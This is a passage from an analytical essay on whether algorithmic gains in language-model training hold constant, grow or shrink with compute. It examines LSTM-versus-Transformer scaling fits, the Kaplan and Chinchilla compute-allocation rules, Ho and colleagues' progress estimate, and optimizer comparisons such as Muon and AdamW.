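| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 19% |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 14% |

The early Transformer outperforms the LSTM at every size in the experiment, even though the LSTM has a smaller coefficient. Their fitted lines cross at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, far below the range of the fit. Dividing the exponents gives a p of 1.33 for the early Transformer, so its gain over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

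Gundlach and colleagues report that the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor) and 29 at a loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor). The first figure is better supported, because the researchers also give a gain of 5.9 at that loss, taken directly from individual training curves. The figure of 29 is an extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve implies that it would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, about eight times as much as its largest run used. At the compute of that largest run, the curves give a gain of roughly 15, so the experiment supports a gain that about doubles within the tested range.

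The early and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent. The researchers conclude that the changes since 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale, which supports the view that gains carry over. But even a small difference in exponents adds up over a large range of compute. Taken at face value, the two fits imply that the modern Transformer's gain over the early one rises from 1.1× at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2.0× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The exponents differ by 0.004, which is more than the statistical error of the fits, but slightly better tuning of either design could produce or remove that difference.

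### The extrapolation to 2023

To estimate the gain in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models that year, though the largest models used more. The estimate depends on whether this figure is the Transformer's compute or the LSTM's.

Suppose the early Transformer has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Its loss above the floor is

74.9 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.089) ≈ 0.81

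The LSTM reaches the same loss with

(39.7 / 0.81)^(1 / 0.067) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which gives a gain of about 1,400.

Now suppose that the LSTM has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Its loss above the floor is

39.7 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.067) ≈ 1.31

The early Transformer reaches that loss with

(74.9 / 1.31)^(1 / 0.089) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

and the gain is only about 230.

The researchers report a gain of 1,309, which is close to the result for a fixed Transformer budget. However, their formal definition of the gain uses the older method's compute, which would give 230. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because the published exponents have three decimal places and the omitted digits could raise the 230 only to about 400.

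The more natural question is how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to match a typical notable model of 2023, and the answer is the larger figure, 1,400. But that figure requires extrapolating the LSTM's curve to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment, compared with about five for the figure of 230. In the researchers' sensitivity analysis, changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter changed their total estimate by a factor of seven to eleven.

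Comparisons with other estimates also depend on whether the compute level refers to the Transformer or the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, somewhat above the 20- to 50-fold gain that Foley and colleagues give for around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fits for the early Transformer give a gain of about 130-fold when the Transformer uses 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about 40-fold when the LSTM does. In either case, the apparent agreement is weak support because the older estimate is based on the compute of an ensemble.

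### Two rules for dividing compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rule for making this choice, based on Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer who follows this rule makes the model about 5.4 times as large and uses only 1.9 times as much text.

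The 2022 Chinchilla study concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so each should rise roughly threefold for a tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues list several features of the earlier Kaplan experiments to which later researchers traced the disagreement. The models were small, and the parameter count left out the vocabulary table, which makes up a large part of a small model. Every run also had a warm-up of the same length, during which the learning rate rises from zero. A fixed warm-up takes up a larger share of a short run, so it can distort comparisons between short and long runs.

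Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the change was worth instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β with that study's fitted values, is correct. They inserted the model size and data that the Kaplan rule prescribes for a given compute C, and then worked out how much compute an optimally divided run would need to reach the same loss. The ratio of the two is the gain:

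gain = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756)^6.512

The two fractions in the brackets are the losses, in the formula, from having too few parameters and too little data. The table shows the values these formulas give.

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters | Kaplan rule: tokens | Chinchilla formula: parameters | Chinchilla formula: tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
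| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million | 960 million | 10 million | 170 million | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 230 million | 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion | 75 billion | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model that is too small, so dividing compute better between parameters and data helps. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules prescribe the same model at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the gain is exactly 1 (no improvement). Above that, the Kaplan rule gives models that are increasingly too large for their data. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, limited data adds 0.43 to the loss, while limited parameters add only 0.09.

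Under the formula, this gain falls from 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1.5 at 10¹⁷ and 1.1 at 10¹⁸, but starts growing again soon after. If the formula still held at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be about 130. A developer who measured the gain only from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the choice of rule stops mattering in large runs.

This gain grows for a different reason than the Transformer's. The Kaplan rule is nearly right at one scale, and its error grows with distance from that scale in either direction. The same would happen with any rule whose exponent is wrong, such as one for setting the learning rate or batch size. Correcting such a rule removes a mistake that gets worse as runs grow, but it does not make the model learn faster than a well-run older model could.

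The historical value of the change therefore depends on how many developers made the mistake. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule, if any, they followed.

### The total

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results into an overall gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer trained by the Kaplan rule, and a factor of 3.7 to the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from improvements that they treat as equally useful at every scale, including mixture-of-experts models, for which they took a factor of 2 from the literature. On a logarithmic scale, the LSTM-to-Transformer switch accounts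 for 72 per cent of the total gain and the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla switch for 16 per cent, or 88 per cent together.

The total of 3,360, like the 1,309, depends on the choice of compute budget. Fixing the LSTM's compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and keeping the factor of 2.6 gives a total of about 600. The scale-dependent changes would still account for about 85 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, so they dominate with either choice.

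The split between the two changes is less certain. The factor of 3.7 for the change of rule applies when the Kaplan-style run has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the combined factor of 1,309 is calculated by fixing the compute of the newer method. If the Chinchilla-style run has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, the change of rule gives a factor of about 7. The change of rule would then account for more of the 1,309 and the Transformer for less, but the product would stay the same.

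Earlier versions of the study gave larger totals, and some commentary still relies on them. Gundlach and colleagues reported a 6,930-fold gain in the abstract of a conference version, and Epoch AI's newsletter discusses a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The newsletter's main criticism, which also applies to the current version, is that the researchers extrapolate from very small runs across at least five orders of magnitude, although the way gains grow with scale may change at larger scales. The current total is well below the 22,000-fold gain that an earlier statistical study estimated for the same period.

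### Other comparisons between architectures

The closest independent support comes from speech recognition. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that loss fell faster with scale for Transformers than for LSTMs. But Gundlach and colleagues also cite other work in which changing the architecture had little effect on the scaling exponents.

Such results are hard to compare, partly because separate teams use different software, data and tuning. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) addressed this by training many Transformer variants with the same software and hardware to find out which scaled best. Earlier scaling studies could not show this because each had used a single Transformer implementation.

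More recent work by Danieli and colleagues provides a check at much larger sizes. They made LSTM-like networks trainable in parallel, then trained versions with up to seven billion parameters. They also trained Transformers and Mamba2, a newer recurrent network from a family called state-space models. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Size | Training tokens | Transformer | Modified LSTM | Mamba2 |
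|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.5 billion | 17.00 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 57.7 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 138.4 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

In Danieli and colleagues' results, the recurrent designs clearly gain on the Transformer as the models grow, although they describe the gaps as stable. The modified LSTM's perplexity is 8 per cent higher than the Transformer's at the smallest size and 4 per cent lower at the largest. Mamba2's advantage over the Transformer grows from 3 to 10 per cent. If the recurrent design itself caused the LSTM's low exponent, the Transformer should have pulled ahead as the models grew.

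However, the modified LSTM is very different from the one Gundlach and colleagues tested. Danieli and colleagues removed the connections between different entries of the hidden state to make the parallel computation practical. They placed the LSTM cell in a deep network modelled on the Transformer, with feed-forward layers between the recurrent ones, and added components from Mamba. The trend is therefore evidence that a recurrent cell can scale well inside a modern network. Measuring the historical gain requires comparing Transformers with plain LSTMs from before 2017, which may still scale as badly as the small experiments suggest.

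The table also compares models at equal size and data, not at equal compute. The parallel method adds operations, and at seven billion parameters each training step took 715 milliseconds for the modified LSTM and 520 for the Transformer. In the same time, the Transformer could have trained on 38 per cent more text. By the Chinchilla formula, the extra text would have lowered its loss by about 0.03, closing most of its 0.04 gap with the LSTM. At 2.9 billion parameters, the same adjustment would put the Transformer ahead. The researchers tried only three learning rates for each model and size, so imperfect tuning of the largest Transformer could also explain part of the trend. On a set of standard language tests, the two seven-billion-parameter models had mixed results.

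*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, each at the best model size for its compute. The best models of both kinds fall close to a single line when loss is plotted against the number of parameters. But for the same compute, the best xLSTM is larger. Its recurrent layers need fewer operations than self-attention, so a developer can train more parameters on about as much text.

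If the whole advantage comes from layers that need less computation, it should change predictably with scale. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, the ratio of self-attention's added computation to the rest of the computation is the context length divided by 12 times the network's width. With a context of 8,192 tokens, this ratio is 67 per cent at a width of 1,024 and 17 per cent at 4,096. The gain from avoiding the added computation should therefore shrink as models get wider and grow as contexts get longer. A team that lengthened the context while enlarging its models could see a constant gain.

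Hybrid models, which combine self-attention with recurrent layers, show how hard it is to establish a difference in exponents, even with large runs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted scaling laws to several designs and checked the predictions against models with up to 32 billion parameters. When each design had its own exponents, the hybrid appeared to scale better than the Transformer, especially with more data. For its numerical comparisons, however, the paper set the exponents for both parameters and data to 0.22 in every design, which it considered more robust. Fixing the exponents makes the other fitted values more stable, but it rules out in advance the kind of difference that Gundlach and colleagues report, so these comparisons can't be evidence that the exponents are equal.

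*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) uses models with up to 3.4 billion parameters, far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, but its fits still lead to different predictions for the largest scales. In the fit of loss against amount of data, the Transformer and the hybrids have almost the same irreducible loss, about 1.82, which suggests that the Transformer would eventually catch up. In another fit, the Transformer's irreducible loss is 0.64, the highest of the designs, which suggests that it would stay behind.

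Differences in exponents can also appear within the Transformer family. Chen and colleagues obtained the largest increases in the exponent from models that grow deeper during training. They found a smaller increase from a simple change to an ordinary Transformer that normalizes the signal between blocks of layers and feeds in the output of an earlier block. They attribute both results to the network using more successive layers for the same compute. This explanation may also apply to the LSTMs of Gundlach and colleagues, which had one layer at every size, but the poor results with two layers show that adding layers to an LSTM does not always help.

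Chen and colleagues also report that a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters used about a twentieth of the compute to match the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of language tests. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so some of this 20-fold reduction may come from better data and other later improvements rather than the new design.

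## The view that gains carry over almost unchanged

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small run and in a large one. The Transformer's growing gain over the LSTM does not fit this assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describing progress in these terms in 2025. In his example, a method with a "compute multiplier" of 2 lets a developer reach 40 per cent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 per cent for $50 million instead of $100 million. The method halves the cost at both budgets, so p is 1.

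### One multiplier for every scale

The standard statistical estimate of progress makes the same assumption. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their results on Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of data D with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

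N_eff = N × e^(u × t)

D_eff = D × e^(v × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the rates at which better methods stretch parameters and data. To match a model built in year t, a developer using the reference year's methods would need e^(u × t) times the parameters and e^(v × t) times the data. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the gain is

g = e^((u + v) × t)

N and D drop out, so the gain depends only on the date and p equals 1 by construction.

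Ho and colleagues estimate that this gain doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their fitted values imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective parameters only about every 12 years. But the researchers could not reliably separate the two rates, and only the combined rate is statistically significant.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the well-known 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023, but the total depends heavily on the period and the rate. A doubling time of exactly 8.4 months would give about 7,400-fold over nine years and 54,000-fold over eleven. Physical compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, and multiplying that by the 22,000-fold gain gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute.

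A constant gain is convenient for developers as well as forecasters. Forethought points out that a developer who knew a method's gain was constant would need to test it at only one scale. Discovering the method later would not make it more valuable either, because its gain would be the same in later, larger runs.

The assumption also implies that small developers benefit as much as large ones, and that a very small model trained with every modern method could match a much larger old one. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence for this, and their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. They call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, partly because it neglects differences between scales. Epoch AI, where most of them worked, also warns against naively applying their model to small compute budgets. Ho and colleagues also calculated one gain that changes with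 scale, since switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule gave a gain of 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for PaLM, a much larger model from 2022.

### What the historical data can test

Ho and colleagues checked whether better methods had changed the scaling exponents. They fitted several versions of their model, each time leaving out one language model and predicting its loss. The table gives the lowest average squared error for each version.

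| What the version allows | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Growing multipliers only (the preferred version) | 0.0486 |
| Growing multipliers and changing exponents | 0.0486 |
| Growing multipliers, with separate exponents for Transformers | 0.0501 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |

A version in which only the exponents changed predicted no better than one with no progress at all, which is good evidence that multipliers account for much of the improvement. But a version in which both exponents and multipliers changed predicted as well as the preferred one, so the prediction errors don't rule out some change in the exponents.

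Ho and colleagues consider that change negligible because the fitted rates were small, around 0.001 to 0.01. In their formula, the rate multiplies the logarithm of the year. If they counted years from the start of the data, a rate of 0.01 would raise an exponent by about 0.024 over eleven years, which is large compared with their estimated exponent of 0.040 for data. If they used the calendar year, the logarithm would rise by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the formula would allow almost no change in the exponents. Either way, the check is weak evidence against a modest change.

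A more direct comparison also shows no clear trend with scale. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved about every 5.9 months, compared with 14.9 months for Megatron-LM and 6.9 months for Gopher. Gopher had a far lower loss than the other two and took much more compute to train. If gains grew strongly with scale, the compute needed to match Gopher should have fallen fastest, but it fell more slowly than the compute needed to match GPT-2. However, noise could hide a real trend, since the halving times for GPT-2 and Megatron-LM differ by a factor of 2.5 even though the two models had similar losses.

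### Shifting a line or making it steeper

Most of these models predate the systems that matter for current forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose lead author is also Ho, covers newer models by combining results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score. It relates the score to training compute F by a straight line:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

A better method can shift the line (a higher b) or make it steeper (a higher k). Setting the capabilities of an old and a new method equal gives

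F_old = e^((b_new − b_old) / k_old) × F_new^(k_new / k_old)

so p is the new slope divided by the old one. With k fixed at an average of 0.168, as the study assumes, and an annual rise in b of 0.297, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold each year.

The researchers acknowledge that compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they did not have enough data to test this. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe. The values were 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. Taken literally, the last two give a p of 0.6, so the newer recipe's gain would shrink by 60 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute. But each estimate comes from only four models, and the researchers distrust the value for LLaMA 3.1.

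### Reversing the changes in controlled experiments

The best evidence that gains carry over comes from training old and new designs under the same conditions. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They adjusted the learning rate for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

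| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | below 1.05 |

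All the gains are below 2, but this test used only one model size. The comparison between the modern Transformer and the early one covers many sizes. Both use the same optimizer, but the early one has four older components. The exponents are 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the early one, which gives a p of about 1.045. This is much closer to 1 than the p of 1.33 for the early Transformer compared with the LSTM.

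Gundlach and colleagues infer that none of the four changes has much effect on the exponent by itself. That is plausible, but they did not scale the changes separately, and a gain that grows with scale could cancel one that shrinks. The models were also small and read only 128 tokens at a time. The researchers expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text, so it could change as developers lengthen the context, even if it doesn't depend on model size.

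They also compared two optimizers across scales. SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, while AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. The two produced nearly parallel loss curves, which suggests that AdamW's gain is roughly constant. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of Transformers, because SGD training was unstable and the paper gives no numerical exponent for SGD. The researchers also found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD training with batches of more than 128 sequences, or about 16,000 tokens. Large runs use large batches to keep many chips busy, so a constant gain in FLOP could understate AdamW's practical advantage in those runs. The comparison does not cover newer optimizers such as Muon.

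### Constant gains do not simply multiply

If each method's gain were constant and independent of the other methods, the total gain would be the product of the separate gains. For the four reversed components, that product is 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 1.33. For all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. The product is about 2.7 times the measured gain in both cases, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from those four newer components.

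The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in the Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Likewise, removing one component from a modern Transformer may hurt performance more than introducing that component originally helped.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from extrapolating the fitted curves to a loss that the Transformers reach with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, although the fits begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Individual training runs give a combined gain of 2.7, only about a quarter less than the product. The fitted curves also imply that the gain rises slowly with scale, to about 2 at 2023 levels of compute, but if it is already 2.7 in the smallest runs, it may stay flat or even fall.

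On either figure, these gains are too small to explain the fast progress that Amodei describes. In 2025 he guessed that better methods now multiply compute by about 4 each year, which would be 16,000-fold over seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, at perhaps 10-fold. Its author has no experience of training language models and considers the estimate rough. Some of the difference could come from better data, methods for handling long texts, and software tuned to particular chips, though such software would not reduce the number of operations.

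### Why the data might set the slope

Gundlach et al. cite Hestness et al. (2017) and Bansal et al. (2022), who found that scaling exponents changed little between architectures or optimizers. On this view, the architecture determines how high the loss curve lies, and the data determine how steeply it falls.

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023) offers one explanation. Suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, some needed constantly and others rarely. A model learns the most useful pieces first. If the k-th most useful piece reduces the loss in proportion to k^(−(1 + s)), then a model that has learned the first n pieces has a remaining loss of roughly

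remaining loss ∝ n^(−s)

The value of s depends on the text, because it describes how quickly the pieces become rarer. Suppose a model trained with compute C learns n = m × C^q pieces. The remaining loss is then proportional to m^(−s) × C^(−q × s), so the scaling exponent is q × s. A method that doubles m learns twice as many pieces at every budget, which lowers the whole loss curve without changing the exponent. Its gain is 2^(1/q) at every scale, or 4 if q is one half.

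A geometric theory from Bahri and colleagues (2024) treats the data as points on a surface with many dimensions, which a model approximates by dividing it into small regions. When the surface has more dimensions, shrinking the regions requires adding more of them, so the loss falls more slowly. A better architecture may use its parameters more efficiently, but it does not change the number of dimensions. Liu and Gore use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about constant gains.

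Comparisons between studies fit the idea that data matter more than the details of the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another team found with the same tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and slightly different web text. The exponent was 0.154 in the Chinchilla study, which used a different tokenizer and different data. This difference is far larger than the change from reversing four components, although the studies also differed in other ways.

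However, the exponent can't depend only on the data. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, and the exponents still differed by a third. In the quantization model, an architecture can change the exponent by changing q, the rate at which extra compute turns into new pieces of knowledge. The LSTM's fixed memory may give it a lower q, because even a larger model would have difficulty learning patterns that depend on distant words.

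The theory also allows better data to change the slope, and data may account for much of recent progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in training data over a similar period. On what it calls a naive interpretation, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress might come from data quality. If so, evidence that architectural gains are constant would cover only a small part of the total.

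### How much a small difference in slope adds up to

With a p of 1.045, increasing compute by six factors of ten multiplies the gain by

10^(6 × 0.045) ≈ 1.9

Rounding in the published exponents alone allows anything from 1.6 to 2.2.

A change of this size is large for someone deciding whether to adopt a single method but small for a long-range forecast, because on Ho and colleagues' trend, better algorithms produce a 1.9-fold gain in about seven and a half months. The early Transformer's gain over the LSTM, by the same calculation, rises about 90-fold over six factors of ten. Describing the four later changes as near-linear is therefore reasonable.

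But the differences can compound over successive rounds of improvement, because the values of p multiply. After four rounds with a p of 1.045 each, the newest method has a p of about 1.19 relative to the oldest, and its gain rises 14-fold over the same range. The total gain would stay nearly constant only if some rounds made the curve slightly flatter and others made it slightly steeper.

### The Transformer as a rare exception

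Ho and colleagues' main estimate assumes that the Transformer, like any other improvement, lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale. Because of this assumption, the estimated gain is nearly constant, at 6.6 for 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for 10²⁵. Allowing Transformers their own exponents did not improve the fit's predictions, but the data mix models with different context lengths, tokenizers and training texts. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison used small models, but it is better evidence on whether the gain changes with scale.

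Anyone who thinks gains usually carry over must therefore accept the Transformer as an exception. A plausible reason is that the LSTM's fixed memory held larger models back, and replacing the LSTM removed that limit. A new activation function or position encoding, by contrast, mostly makes an already scalable design somewhat more efficient. If this is right, other large exceptions should be rare and should come from removing similar limits.

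Even if most methods have nearly constant gains across scales, a few whose gains vary with scale can account for most of the total gain at large scale. Including these exceptions greatly changes estimates of historical progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

A single exception, an improvement whose gain grows with scale, can also look like steady progress. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made their models larger, their measured advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing without any new discovery. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the gain of current designs over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year as training runs get larger, but the gain of the same models over ordinary Transformers does not grow.

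## The view that gains shrink: optimizers and data filtering

The third view is that gains shrink as compute grows. The best evidence for it comes from newer optimizers and from filters that remove low-quality text from the training data.

### How AdamW and Muon work

At each training step, the network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the software calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss. The optimizer turns the gradient into an update. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, handles every parameter separately. For a parameter w with gradient g, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

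m_new = β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v_new = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

Leaving out two minor corrections, the parameter then becomes

w_new = w − η × m_new / √v_new − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate. Dividing by the square root of v makes a parameter with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients. The last term, weight decay, pulls each parameter slightly towards zero, and λ sets the strength of this pull.

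Muon, an optimizer from 2024, treats each parameter matrix as a unit. A matrix acts more strongly along some directions than others, and its singular values measure these strengths. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, as AdamW does, then sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient to 1. If the average is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon still moves the matrix equally far in both. The exact calculation is slow, so implementations usually approximate it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers, while AdamW updates the vocabulary table and the smaller sets of parameters.

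### Speed-ups that fall with model size

Designers of new optimizers often claim that theirs train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that much of the claimed speedup came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW runs. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They used one to eight times the amount of data Chinchilla recommends, which they took to be 20 tokens per parameter.

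For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the weight decay. They kept any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no further change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. For another six, they retuned only the settings whose best value changes with scale. They then fitted formulas to these 12 cases to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

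Wen and colleagues measured the gain by fitting a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of data at each model size, then using it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. Both models are the same size, so the ratio of data is also the ratio of compute, apart from the extra work Muon does at each step. They say a good implementation keeps that extra work below 10 per cent.

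No alternative beat the tuned AdamW by more than a factor of about 1.4. The fastest alternatives, including Muon and Soap, all work on whole matrices. Their gain fell from a factor of 1.3 or 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, 10 per cent extra computation per step would cancel the gain. The largest Muon model averaged 66.98 on a set of standard language tests, and the matching AdamW model averaged 67.15. The researchers fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predict that Muon will have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at seven billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

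The decline is slow when expressed as a p. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute rises about 85-fold between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, so a fall in Muon's gain from 1.4 to 1.1 gives a p of about 0.95. This is about as far from 1 as the p of 1.045 for the modern Transformer against the early one. But Muon's starting gain is so small that even a slow decline soon eliminates it. If the trend continued, Muon would reach its crossover at about three billion parameters, or about four billion if the starting gain was 1.3.

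For a given model size, the gains of the matrix-based optimizers rose with the amount of data. A comparison at a fixed model size can produce such a rise by itself, as in the earlier example of a method that makes parameters more effective. By the Chinchilla formula, such a method's gain would rise from 1.2 at 20 tokens per parameter to 1.4 at 160. But it would fall only slightly as models grow, from 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.34 at 1.2 billion. Measuring gains at a fixed model size may therefore explain the rise with data, but it explains only a small part of the fall with model size.

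Imperfect tuning is a more serious concern, because the fall in Muon's gain reflects a tiny difference in loss. By the same formula, a gain of 1.1 lowers the loss of the 1.2-billion-parameter model by less than 0.01 at the largest amount of data, and a gain of 1.3 lowers it by 0.02. Slightly better settings for Muon could restore much of the missing gain. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at this size only for AdamW, and those settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

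Lion and Adam-mini, two optimizers that save memory, ran at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW. Lion fell further behind as models grew, while Adam-mini caught up.

### Weight decay as a possible cause

A follow-up study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the decline comes from the usual form of weight decay rather than from how Muon computes the update direction.

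Modern Transformers rescale the signal between layers, so doubling every number in a matrix leaves the network's output almost unchanged. What matters is the matrix's direction, if one thinks of all its numbers as a single long vector. A step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. Updates tend to lengthen the vector and weight decay shortens it, until the two effects balance. Suppose that successive updates are unrelated and have length U before the optimizer multiplies them by the learning rate. The vector's length R then settles where

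η² × U² = 2 × η × λ × R²

and each step turns the vector by an angle of about

η × U / R = √(2 × η × λ)

Weight decay therefore indirectly helps set how fast the network learns. In practice, successive updates are correlated because the optimizer averages over recent steps, but the product of η and λ still largely determines the angle.

The follow-up study proposes Hyperball, which controls the angle directly. It keeps each matrix at its initial length R and gives every update a length of η × R, so the learning rate η alone sets how far each update turns the matrix. Developers can combine it with Muon (MuonH) or Adam (AdamH).

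At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay again gained about 10 per cent over AdamW. MuonH gained 20 to 30 per cent, and its gain grew as the data increased from one to eight times the Chinchilla recommendation. These figures show that the gain at that size can be larger, but they don't show that it stays constant as models grow, because they cover only one model size.

The researchers also report a larger comparison, with eight billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, in which MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. By the Chinchilla formula, AdamW would need about 1.7 times the data to close that gap. This would be a larger gain than at 1.2 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand, so a poorly tuned AdamW run could account for some of it. On a public benchmark with a small model, Hyperball made almost no difference to Muon.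 The two versions finished with losses of 3.2790 and 3.2782 after 3,325 steps.

Hyperball also makes settings tuned on small models easier to reuse on large ones. Across a wide range of depths and widths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and by a factor of 2 to 4 without it. Without Hyperball, reusing Muon's small-model settings in a large run could therefore shrink Muon's gain.

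### Muon in smaller and larger runs

Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Muon*, found that the optimizer's gain over AdamW did not decline across models with 17.5 million to 203 million parameters. Muon reached the same loss with 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's compute, and the saving grew slightly with model size. This gain of about twofold is much larger than the 1.3- or 1.4-fold gain that Wen and colleagues measured at a similar size.

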